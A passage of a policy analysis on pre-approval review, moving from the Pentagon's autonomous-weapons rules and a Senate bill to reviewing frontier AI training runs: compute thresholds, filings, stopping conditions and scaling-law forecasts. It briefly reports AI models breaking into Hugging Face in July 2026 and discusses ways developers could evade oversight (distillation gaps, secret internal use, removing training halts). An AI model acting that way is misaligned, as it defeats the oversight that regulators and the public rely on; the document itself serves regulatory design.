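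Moving the early review ahead of prototyping would leave the reviewer with less evidence than officials normally have now. The under secretary would have to verify the design before the department decided to build a prototype, when engineers may still be choosing between several. This might save money on an expensive aircraft, but it could be a nuisance for software, because a programmer can often build and discard a prototype within a day or two.

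The term "artificial intelligence capability" causes more difficulty, because the bill never defines it. The bill divides AI capabilities into two levels. Level 2 includes any that use data protected by federal privacy or health-data rules, and any whose failure would severely affect a mission. These are levels of risk, although the bill calls them "levels of human judgment". Both levels face the same two reviews, and the only extra requirement for Level 2 is a privacy assessment.

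So a program that sorts soldiers' medical records would seem to need review. But the early checks require it to "complete engagements" within an intended time and area, or else to stop or get new operator input. A medical-records program has no engagements to complete. One exception also covers autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which might exempt the program. Congress would need to resolve this ambiguity before anyone could tell whether the Pentagon's use of frontier models for planning and analysis required approval.

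If the answer were yes, the workload could be very large. Bajak reported in 2023 that the Pentagon had more than 800 unclassified AI projects. If each needed one approval, renewed every three years, the under secretary would have to decide about 270 renewals a year, or roughly one every working day. The number would be lower in practice, because some of those projects would be exempt and the bill treats a "substantially similar variant" of an approved system as approved too. Still, an official making that many decisions could hardly study each one in depth.

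The three-year limit would usefully force the department to look again at old approvals, including those of weapons already in service, which would go through review "as if" they had never been deployed. But three years is a poor fit for both weapons and AI, because an early approval could lapse several times before a major weapon was ready, while a three-year-old model may be several generations out of date. The directive requires a new review when a weapon's algorithms, missions or targets change substantially, which is probably a better rule for software. The bill's rules on retesting after changes are a partial equivalent.

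Some of the bill's exceptions are broader than the directive's. An operator-supervised weapon that intercepts sudden or massed attacks on troops or equipment would be exempt wherever it was used, as long as its targets were equipment. The bill's exceptions would also exempt weapons from the testing requirements, whereas the directive's exemptions cover only senior review. The Pentagon could still keep its own rules for the weapons the bill exempts.

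Another exception would allow weapons that no operator continuously monitors. The Secretary would first have to review such a weapon and find it safer and more reliable than approved alternatives that an operator continuously supervises. Any one of the defence committees could then block the exception by objecting within 30 days. Courts might not enforce this condition, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot use a veto of this kind in place of passing a law.

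The bill lets the under secretary waive only the updated legal review, in response to a real conflict or for "compelling national interest". It has no general waiver of the reviews in cases of urgent need. These terms are nearly the reverse of those in the 2012 directive. As drafted, a waiver of the updated legal review may last "for longer than one year". The senators presumably meant "no longer than one year", but a lawyer could read the text literally.

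### What happened to the bill in Congress

The Coons-Reed bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee on the day it was introduced (FastDemocracy, *S 4707*, 2026). Two days later, the committee finished a draft of the 2027 defence act, and the draft's provisions on autonomous weapons largely matched the bill's, according to the Arms Control Association. The Republican majority accepted that language into the base text, which suggests that senators from both parties were comfortable with it. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) lists the language as section 1647, under the same title as the Coons-Reed bill's main section.

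The committee also included substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam in its draft. The draft would ban the use of autonomy and AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository could eventually provide the evidence that the reviews lack. Other bills remained separate, including Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

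The defence act then stalled in the Senate. On July 14, a motion to limit debate on taking it up failed 50 to 46, with 60 votes needed to pass (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) lists a further step on the same motion on July 27. The House passed its own version 216 to 212 in July (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). The two chambers would have to agree on a single text before section 1647 could become law, and its wording could change a good deal before then.

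### Changes inside the Pentagon in 2026

President Trump ordered an update to the directive in June. If the department has issued it, section 251 requires the department to explain the changes to the defence committees, but not to the public.

The Pentagon has reorganized how it buys drones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems who reports directly to the department's leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In November he issued guidance to reform the long approval processes for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Many of those weapons would be exempt from senior review anyway, as long as an operator supervises them while they defend a base or a vehicle against drones.

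The most ambitious change is the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on September 30. It would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters with powers like those of an armed service. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo in which a planning team called Project Agincourt set the command's timetable. The department is to choose a commander by January 7, 2027, and the command should reach its first operational stage by October 1, 2027.

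A new combatant command needs authorization from Congress. The Senate committee's draft would create one for robotic and autonomous systems, but the team wrote in its memo that if Congress does not pass legislation, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

The new command would still be subject to senior review, because the directive applies across the department. But its mission is to build unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers, so it may send the three officials more weapons than they have ever had to consider and ask for decisions sooner. It would also be likely to request urgent waivers.

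The Senate draft would make the head of the proposed command the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems, according to a summary in PolicyRisk's *S4784*. The organization that wanted a weapon would then produce much of the evidence for approving it. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation could provide an independent check, but this again depends on the size of that office.

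### Lessons for two-stage approval

The Pentagon has not publicly confirmed any case in which the review before fielding caught something that the review before development had missed, or in which an early refusal saved it from building a bad weapon. Without such cases, researchers can't tell whether two approvals work better than one, and the public record can't support a claim that the procedure has made weapons safer. People who propose similar reviews for AI therefore can't cite it as a proven success, but they can cite it as evidence that a large organization was willing to adopt two approvals and keep them when it rewrote its policy.

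Even a complete list of decisions would be hard to interpret, because programme staff may improve or drop a weak proposal after an early talk with the working group, without any formal refusal. If the three officials had approved every weapon they saw, it could mean that they approve anything or that only good proposals reached them. A record of what changed between the first consultation and the final decision would be more informative than the approval rate.

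The six years without a case show that definitions and exemptions can leave a demanding procedure with nothing to review, so officials get no practice in using it. A regulator could check for this in advance by applying a proposed rule to the weapons or models of the past few years and counting how many would have needed review.

Some of the secrecy is probably unnecessary. The Pentagon has good reasons to hide how a weapon chooses its targets, but an enemy would learn very little from an annual count of reviews, refusals and waivers. Very small counts are an exception, because a change from zero to one could reveal that a secret weapon exists.

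Outsiders could judge reviews of frontier models more easily than weapons approvals in one respect, because anyone with access to a released model can look for dangers that the reviewers missed. If reviewers refused a model, or the developer used it only internally, outsiders would depend on published records, as they do with weapons.

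## Choosing which training runs to review and what the developer must file

A pre-training review would start with a rule for which planned runs developers must report. The developer would file a description of each run the rule covered, and outside reviewers would check the filing, ask questions and inspect whatever already existed, such as the data centre. Depending on how the review was designed, they would then only keep the filing on record, attach conditions to the run, or decide whether it could start. During training, the developer would report how the model was developing.

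The rule for choosing which training runs to review matters as much as the review itself. A bad rule could leave reviewers with as little to do as the Pentagon's reviewers had in the directive's first six years, or overwhelm them with small experiments.

### Why planned compute is the usual trigger

Ideally, a regulator would select runs by how dangerous the resulting model will be, but developers often discover a model's capabilities only after training or even deploying it, as Belfield (2024) pointed out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. They know the planned compute much earlier, because they have to reserve the chips. Compute is also a single number broadly related to capability, and the largest runs cost too much to hide easily.

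Belfield expected regulators to deal with only five to ten companies, each doing one or two frontier runs a year. That would mean 5 to 20 filings a year, a small fraction of the about 270 renewals that the Coons-Reed bill could require.

Compute can't be the only condition, because some large runs produce narrow models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training takes more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the rules even at 10^24 FLOP. The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm to health, security or society. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses this risk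 if its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

The US government's 2023 reporting rule and Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for government approval of frontier models, both used 10^26 FLOP instead. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold and well below the American one. When Salvador wrote, no existing model had reached 10^26 FLOP, so the scheme would have begun with nothing to review, much as senior review did. That was easier to defend for AI than for weapons, because training compute had grown more than fourfold a year since 2017. At that pace, the largest runs would go from GPT-4's compute to 10^26 FLOP in little more than a year.

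### A worked example

Engineers estimate the compute for pre-training with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that become the model's weights) and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about two operations to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust that parameter takes about four more.

Suppose a developer plans a model with 2 × 10^11 parameters and 3 × 10^13 training tokens. Pre-training will take about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above a threshold of 10^25 and below one of 10^26. (The rule applies to models that use all their parameters for every token. Many large models use only some of them at a time, and engineers then count only the active ones.)

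The developer also plans to spend 7 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, which takes the total to 1.06 × 10^26. A regulator with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would review this model if it counted all training, but not if it counted only pre-training. Salvador's scheme counts both pre-training and later training, so it would cover the model.

Smaller choices about what to count can also change whether a training run crosses a threshold. As a general rule, the European Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. But it can leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of separate reward models, which score the main model's answers. If a tenth of the reinforcement learning compute in the example went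 to training a reward model, the total under these rules would be 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under 10^26.

The Commission accepts estimates up to 30% above or below the true figure, so the developer's 1.06 × 10^26 could mean anything from about 7.4 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. A regulator could therefore require a filing whenever the top of the range crosses the threshold.

If the developer decides on its reinforcement learning budget only after pre-training, a regulator with the higher threshold will also learn of the model late, when about a third of the compute has been used. The Commission asks developers who start below the European threshold to keep tracking their compute throughout the model's life, and to notify it if they expect to cross that threshold. This is sensible, but a notice sent at that point comes too late for a review of the original plan.

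### What a compute threshold misses

In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "parent" model. The Commission's rules don't count the parent's training compute toward the smaller model's total. Suppose a firm pre-trains a model a tenth the size of the one above on the same amount of text, then trains it on 10^12 tokens written by the larger model. The pre-training takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and generating and learning from the new text adds roughly 5 × 10^23. The total, about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, is less than half the European threshold, even though the smaller model may have learned some of its parent's most dangerous skills.

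This gap is probably widest when one company distils another's model. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, which might well include the developer's own distilled versions. It can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but only after learning that the model exists, and training will usually have finished by then.

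A similar gap arises when a company modifies someone else's model. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the company may become legally responsible for the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the example, a third is about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so another company could use 3 × 10^25 FLOP for further training, three times the threshold for a new model, without exceeding that share.

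Any fixed threshold becomes weaker as training becomes more efficient. Salvador gave the example of DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was the best model of 2021 on a widely used test of general knowledge. By late 2023, Mistral-7B did better with 7 billion parameters. The comparison is old and concerns size rather than compute, but it illustrates the problem. If the compute needed for a given skill halved every year, a skill that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years.

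Whether a regulator should raise or lower the threshold over time depends on the threshold's purpose. Belfield wanted it to rise so that it would continue to cover only the few most advanced models. The EU's definition also follows the frontier, because it compares a model with the most advanced models of its time. But if the concern is a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as that ability takes fewer resources to produce. A single number can't serve both purposes for long. Salvador's partial solution was to let the regulator include models below the threshold if they had unusual designs or worrying forecasts.

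### Salvador's approval scheme

Salvador modelled the scheme mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. The scheme divides a model's life into five phases (ideation, before training, training, demonstrating compliance, and after deployment), and the developer needs the regulator's approval to move from each phase to the next.

During ideation, the developer discusses its plans informally with the regulator and reports how much compute it intends to use. If the figure is over the threshold, a board normally takes charge, made up of independent machine learning experts, officials and any consultants it asks for. The developer then applies for permission to train. The application has five parts:

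- the model's architecture, training data and planned deployment;
- a timeline that gives the compute for each kind of training;
- forecasts of the model's test scores at several points during the run, with a tolerance range for each;
- safety measures that would still work if the model turned out somewhat more capable than expected;
- security for every site where the developer will train or store the model.

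The board can inspect the developer's facilities and records before it decides. Once training starts, the developer saves intermediate versions of the model, called checkpoints, and tests them. If a score falls outside its forecast range, the developer must revise its later forecasts and may have to tighten security. In extreme cases the board can pause the run, for example if a third of the way through training the model already matches the best in the world and is still improving quickly.

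During the months of training, the regulator and the developer agree on what the finished model must demonstrate and how to test it. Salvador wanted these requirements to be as concrete as those for aircraft, whose emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after a crash landing. After training, the developer runs the agreed tests. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a document that sets the conditions for its use.

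Salvador argued that developers would have good reason to forecast accurately, because they would pay for unnecessary security if they forecast too high and risk a pause if they forecast too low. This is plausible, but a developer could avoid both penalties by giving very wide ranges. Salvador would allow wide ranges for novel models if the developer narrowed them during training, so the board would have to judge whether a range reflected the developer's real uncertainty.

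Under the scheme, a developer that misses a deadline in the approved schedule may get its final approval later. This could discourage developers from voluntarily pausing to investigate a strange result, even though a delay would be useful then.

Salvador allowed for a first version that would require approval only before release, with approval before training added later, when models become more attractive to thieves.

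### From notice to prior approval

Belfield described a more gradual route to the same point, in which companies at first only have to notify the government of a planned frontier run. As models become more capable, regulators start to require a risk assessment before training. This could be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is acceptably safe. It would cover the model's expected capabilities and risks, as well as the developer's security and plans for testing, and outside assessors could comment on it. Eventually, each run might need regulators' approval, as rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments already do.

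Three other duties would grow in parallel. Companies would go from describing their security to meeting set standards, from reporting large data centres to accepting audits of how they use them, and from sharing safety test results to needing permission to release their models. To enforce all this, governments could deny advanced chips to companies that didn't take part.

The gradual approach lets a regulator learn from a few years of notices before it has to refuse anything. But each step needs a new political decision, and the most demanding step comes last, possibly too late for the models that most needed it.

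Belfield thought that sharing a risk assessment would add little work, since companies already plan such expensive runs carefully. That is probably true of the paperwork, but prior approval also means waiting. If 50,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each stood idle for a 30-day review, the developer would lose $72 million. In practice, it could use most of the chips for other work in the meantime, or file its plans a month earlier.

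Belfield's plan also depends on frontier training remaining huge and concentrated. If developers could spread a run across many small sites, or needed far less compute, audits of large data centres would miss more frontier training runs.

### The rules governments have adopted

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI (EO 14110) created the first US requirement to report frontier training runs. According to Belfield, companies had to notify the government before a run, describe how they protected the training process and the weights, and share the results of safety tests. They also had to report large data centres and large cloud computing jobs for foreign customers. Officials could not refuse a run under these rules. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

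The EU still requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 FLOP. Because developers allocate compute in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the training compute before the large pre-training run begins. Its guidelines are not binding, but they set out how it intends to enforce the law.

The notice can still arrive after training has started. Pre-training the model in the worked example would take about three weeks on 50,000 chips, so a developer that made its estimate the day before training began and took the full two weeks to file would notify the Commission more than halfway through the run.

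The notice also contains little information. It gives the compute estimate to two significant figures and explains how the developer made it. The Commission asks for capability forecasts only from developers who argue that their model should be exempt from the stricter duties.

The EU is stricter than the Pentagon about exemptions. The Pentagon's directive exempts some weapons because of how the armed forces plan to use them, but the Commission doesn't accept planned safeguards as a reason to exempt a model. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of pre-training, even though nobody has to approve the run.

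| | US order of 2023 | EU AI Act | Salvador's scheme | Belfield's final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP, with some flexibility | About 10^26 FLOP at first, rising over time |
| Deadline for filing | Before the run | Two weeks after the developer knows it will cross the threshold | Before the run | Before the run |
| Contents | Notice, security, test results | Compute estimate and method | Design, timeline, forecasts, safety, security | Expected capabilities and risks, security, test plans |
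| Can officials stop the run from starting? | No | Not under the notice duty | Yes | Yes |

Developers can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice to show how they meet their wider duties, or they can comply in other ways. Under the code, each developer of a model with systemic risk writes a Safety and Security Framework. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), one of the code's commitments is that a developer must assign responsibility within the company for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power.

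The code carries less legal weight than a formal technical standard. Only a harmonised standard gives a developer the presumption that it complies with the law, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

Enforcement began on August 2, 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

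Checking the answers will be harder. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). In a November open letter, several civil society groups complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

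### The Pentagon's seven early checks applied to a training run

The Department of Defense wrote its early checks for weapons, but most have at least a partial counterpart in a training run.

Human judgement over the use of force has no direct counterpart in frontier AI review, because a general-purpose model has no fixed operator and usually no weapon. The closest equivalent is the developer's decision about which actions the model may take in internal use without asking an employee.

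The Pentagon's check on time and area applies only to the training run itself, for which a reviewer can set a maximum amount of compute, an end date and a list of approved data centres. Nobody can set a boundary around everything a model might learn. Salvador's tolerance ranges are rather like the rule that a weapon must stop or get new operator input if it strays outside its limits, since a surprising test score can lead to a pause.

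For a frontier model, the "non-targets" would include anyone a user or the model itself might harm. Before training, a developer can address some of this risk by leaving dangerous material out of the data and choosing a cautious form of release. Still, the parallel with autonomous weapons is weak.

The safety and security requirement has two parts. Protection against tampering transfers well to AI training, because a thief can steal weights and a saboteur can slip harmful examples into the training data. The other part, that the design itself should minimize failures, has no good counterpart in a training recipe.

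The Pentagon's test plans for autonomous weapons could be used for frontier AI with almost no changes. A developer's plan should replace enemy action with people who try to defeat the model's safeguards. It should also include extra training or tools to bring out abilities that a simple test would miss.

In place of the Pentagon's AI principles, a reviewer could ask how the developer will follow its own published safety framework, or the one it wrote under the EU code. But a company can write itself an undemanding framework, whereas the department sets the principles that Pentagon programmes must follow.

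A developer's lawyers can also do a preliminary legal review, but it would be narrower than the Pentagon's. Pentagon lawyers can conclude that a weapon would break the law of war, while few laws limit what a model may be able to do. The developer's lawyers can still check copyright, data contracts and any duty to notify a regulator.

### A filing for a training run

These counterparts and the parts of Salvador's and Belfield's schemes that a reviewer can use suggest a filing with seven items. A cover sheet would give the compute estimate, what the estimate includes, and the name of the executive responsible for the run.

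| Item | What a reviewer can verify on the day | What remains a promise or a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether it fits the developer's contracts and product plans | That the developer won't later use or release the model in other ways |
| Forecast | The arithmetic and the results from smaller models | The abilities of the full model |
| Security of weights | Protections already in place at each site | That they will hold, and that the developer will maintain them |
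| Data exclusions | Filters and the data collected so far | The contents of data not yet collected or generated |
| Test plan | Whether the tests exist, run on an earlier model and have staff and compute | That the developer will run them fully and report the results |
| Stopping conditions | Whether each is measurable and somebody has the power to stop the run | That this person will stop it |
| Planned internal use | Existing access controls and written rules | How employees will really use the model |

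The cover sheet is the easiest part to check. The European Commission's second formula for compute multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Suppose the developer in the worked example has 50,000 chips that can each perform 989 trillion operations a second, and expects to achieve 40% of that speed. The chips would need about 62 days to perform 1.06 × 10^26 operations, including 21 days for pre-training. If the developer has reserved them for 120 days, the reviewer should ask what the other 58 days are for.

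There may be an innocent explanation, such as testing or a margin for breakdowns. Belfield described a way to check usage later by sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an undeclared run, and the auditor learns nothing else about what the chip is doing.

The forecast should give ranges for results on named tests, including tests of dangerous abilities, and show how the developer arrived at them. During the review, a reviewer can repeat the calculation and check it against the smaller models, but this doesn't establish how far the forecast can be trusted. It is even harder to hold the developer to the stated purpose, because a general-purpose model can do many things that its developer never listed. The form of release is the most useful part of the purpose statement, since publishing the weights is irreversible.

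To assess security, a reviewer can inspect locks, staff access and computer networks, and hire experts to try to break in. Belfield cited a scale of security levels, from SL1 to SL5, devised by RAND, a US research organization. A developer at SL3 could probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest insiders, but no company had reached that level in 2024. A filing should give the level of each place that will hold a copy of the weights, because a thief could steal them from the least secure one.

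Data exclusions might cover detailed instructions for making a virus more contagious. They should also cover the questions in the developer's own tests, since a model that has seen the answers will score misleadingly well. The reviewer can sample the data, but even a large sample could miss many forbidden documents. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, the example's training data contains 30 billion documents. A random sample of a million that turned up nothing forbidden would put the rate below about 3 in a million, by the same calculation as for the drone's test trials, so the full set could still contain about 90,000 forbidden documents. A targeted search of all the text would be much better, though it would find only what the reviewer thought to look for.

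It also wouldn't cover data that doesn't exist yet. In the example, about two-thirds of the compute goes to reinforcement learning, and the developer may still be writing the tasks for it when pre-training begins. A reviewer could ask for a second, shorter filing once those tasks are written.

The developer should file its test plan and stopping conditions together. Each condition should name a test, a score and a deadline. For example, if any checkpoint can break into a specified practice network unaided, the developer pauses within 24 hours and informs the reviewer. The reviewer can confirm that the practice network exists and watch the developer run the test on its previous model. "We will stop if the model becomes dangerous" is useless as a condition because it specifies none of these things.

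The developer might not pause as promised, particularly with a competitor close behind. It could make the promise more credible by programming its training software to halt at each checkpoint until someone outside the project enters the test results. The reviewer could check that the halt works before the run starts, although the developer's engineers might still be able to remove it.

The developer should list planned internal use as a separate item in the filing because its employees may be the first people the model can harm, or the first to use it against others. The developer should state when employees will start to use the model, for which tasks, how many copies will run at once, and what access they will have to the internet and the company's own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI found that a research model used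 only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role, as Andrš (2026) recounted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*.

Andrš argued that the AI Act may apply even to models that a company never releases. This is disputable because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A rule for pre-training review could avoid the dispute by covering every training run above the threshold, whatever the developer plans to do with the model. The rule would still be hard to enforce. Salvador warned that a company could secretly use a model internally, and no one can inspect a model's use at the time of filing because the model doesn't exist yet.

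## Testing the forecast of what a training run will produce

The forecast in a developer's filing is hard to judge because it concerns abilities that don't exist yet. Developers usually make it in two steps. They predict how well the large model will predict text, then try to work out what a model with that level of skill will be able to do. Researchers have strong evidence that the first step can work, and much weaker evidence for the second.

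### From small runs to the loss of a large one

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better. A loss of 2.10 corresponds to typically giving the right token a probability of about 12%, and a loss of 1.84 to about 16%.

A scaling law is a formula that relates loss to the scale of training. The simplest version uses only compute:

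L(C) = L0 + a × C^(−b)

- L(C) is the loss of a model that took C FLOP to train.
- L0 is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute the developer uses, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- a sets how much avoidable loss there is at a given amount of compute.
- b sets how fast the avoidable loss shrinks as compute grows.

Developers choose L0, a and b to fit the losses of small models, then put the compute of the large run into the formula. Suppose the developer planning to pre-train a model with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP has trained three small ones. (The losses are invented.)

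| Compute (FLOP) | Loss |
|---|---|
| 3.6 × 10^20 | 2.498 |
| 3.6 × 10^21 | 2.265 |
| 3.6 × 10^22 | 2.100 |
| 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.842 (forecast) |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.233, and the next lowers it by 0.165, or 71% as much. If each further tenfold increase lowers the loss by 71% as much as the one before, the next three will lower it by 0.117, 0.083 and 0.059, bringing it to about 1.84. This pattern corresponds to L0 = 1.70, a ≈ 970 and b = 0.15.

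This calculation magnifies errors in the small runs. If the middle loss were 2.275 instead of 2.265, each gain would be 78% of the one before, the forecast would fall by 0.07 to 1.77, and the estimate of L0 would change by 0.24.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found the same problem in practice. They made several independent fits, each from 128 runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed well near the data but gave very different values of L0, so their predictions diverged for much larger models. Tuning mattered even more. With only 4 combinations of training settings at each size, the researchers could see no scaling law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. A reviewer should therefore ask how many small runs the developer did and how carefully it tuned them.

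Done well, this kind of forecast can extrapolate from much smaller models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a scaling law to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and without using any of its partial results, the company very closely predicted the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data.

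### From loss to what the model can do

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a dangerous skill may affect only a tiny share of that text. Even a good forecast of a basic skill may be little help in predicting how well a model will do on a long task that depends on it.

Suppose a cyberattack takes 50 steps, and the model gets each one right with probability *r*. If the steps are independent and a single mistake ruins the attack, the chance of success is *r*^50.

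| Reliability per step | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |

Raising the success rate of each step from 90% to 98% makes the attack about 70 times as likely to succeed. If a developer forecasts that each step will succeed 97% of the time, give or take two percentage points, the attack's chance of success could be anywhere from 8% to 61%.

In real tasks, a model can often notice a mistake and try again, which makes forecasting even harder. If a model that gets each step right 90% of the time noticed every mistake and could retry each step once, its reliability per step would rise to 99%, and its success rate on the whole task would rise from 0.5% to 61%. Someone could achieve this without further training, just by writing better software around the model.

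Testing a small model on the whole attack would give little warning. If the model succeeds 0.5% of the time, there is about a 60% chance that it would fail all of 100 attempts, and the developer might conclude that it can't carry out the attack. Measuring its performance on the individual steps is much more informative.

OpenAI used a related method to forecast GPT-4's coding ability. It predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. On a logarithmic scale, going from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as going from 10% to 100%, so progress on hard problems shows up early. The company sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty. Its forecasts were fairly accurate, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The 15 omitted problems are the most relevant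 to a safety reviewer, who mainly wants to know about tasks that small models almost never manage.

Later studies suggest that developers can forecast a model's average performance better than its performance on individual tasks. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) could predict a larger model's average accuracy across a set of tasks from small runs, but their predictions for individual tasks were much noisier. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined the 46 tasks in that work and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, performance got worse with scale, went up and down, jumped suddenly, or was too noisy or showed too little trend to extrapolate.

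They also compared results on ten of the tasks with another group's, and three of the tasks showed different trends. On Commonsense QA, a test of everyday knowledge, one group's models improved steadily while the other's went up and down, possibly because the groups offered different numbers of answer choices.

The 39% figure is probably too pessimistic for a frontier developer, which can test much larger models and use finer measures than the share of right answers. Lourie, Hu and Cho expected that better techniques might overcome some of the difficulty. But these were mostly short question-and-answer tests, and long tasks with tools are probably harder to forecast. A reviewer also cares about particular dangerous abilities, so being able to predict the average is of little help.

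Changes to the training data cause a further problem. Lourie and colleagues (2026) relied on earlier evidence that models with the same loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size and design, as long as they were trained on the same data. This no longer holds if the data changes. Developers usually change their data between generations, and a reviewer might also want them to remove dangerous material as a safety measure. Removing a small amount of virology could make the model much less useful to someone building a weapon while barely changing its loss.

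### Gains from reinforcement learning

Most of the evidence on scaling laws concerns pre-training. But in the example of a 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP run, about two-thirds of the compute goes to reinforcement learning, where forecasting is newer and extrapolates less far.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on the question. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of problems a model solved:

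R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after C units of reinforcement learning compute, and R0 is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling the model approaches, Cmid is the compute at which it has made half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. An S-shape suits pass rates because they can't go above 100%.

Their main test used a model with 8 billion parameters and about 53,000 maths problems, with 1,000 kept out of training to measure progress. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the earliest part, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. A larger model's results also followed its curve from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours.

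This is encouraging, but the curves were fitted to the early part of the same runs they predicted, so a developer couldn't put such a forecast in a filing before training starts. The forecasts also extended to only two to three times the compute used for fitting, compared with 10,000 times for the forecast of GPT-4's loss. The estimated ceiling also depended on engineering details. It rose from 52% to 61% when the researchers did the calculations in the model's last layer at higher numerical precision, so a small numerical fix could make a forecast obsolete.

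In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such forecasts also work for skills outside the training data. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B, an open model, on 48,000 maths problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, to check the forecasts. The maths forecasts held up well, but those for coding and planning were much less reliable. Averages were again steadier than single tests.

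They also compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler one in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. The two curves were often almost identical over the first 200 steps. After that, the maths-only model kept improving roughly along the simpler curve, while the model that also learned coding levelled off. A developer with only the early data could hardly have known which curve to file.

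Results from one model family may not carry over to another. The same maths training moved Qwen and Google's Gemma in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics.

A forecast should also specify how many attempts the model gets. On a reasoning task called BoxNet, maths training raised Qwen's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with a single attempt, and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts at each problem. The rates for 1,024 attempts are more relevant to an attacker who can easily check whether an attempt has worked and loses nothing by failing.

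### How forecasts of frontier models have turned out

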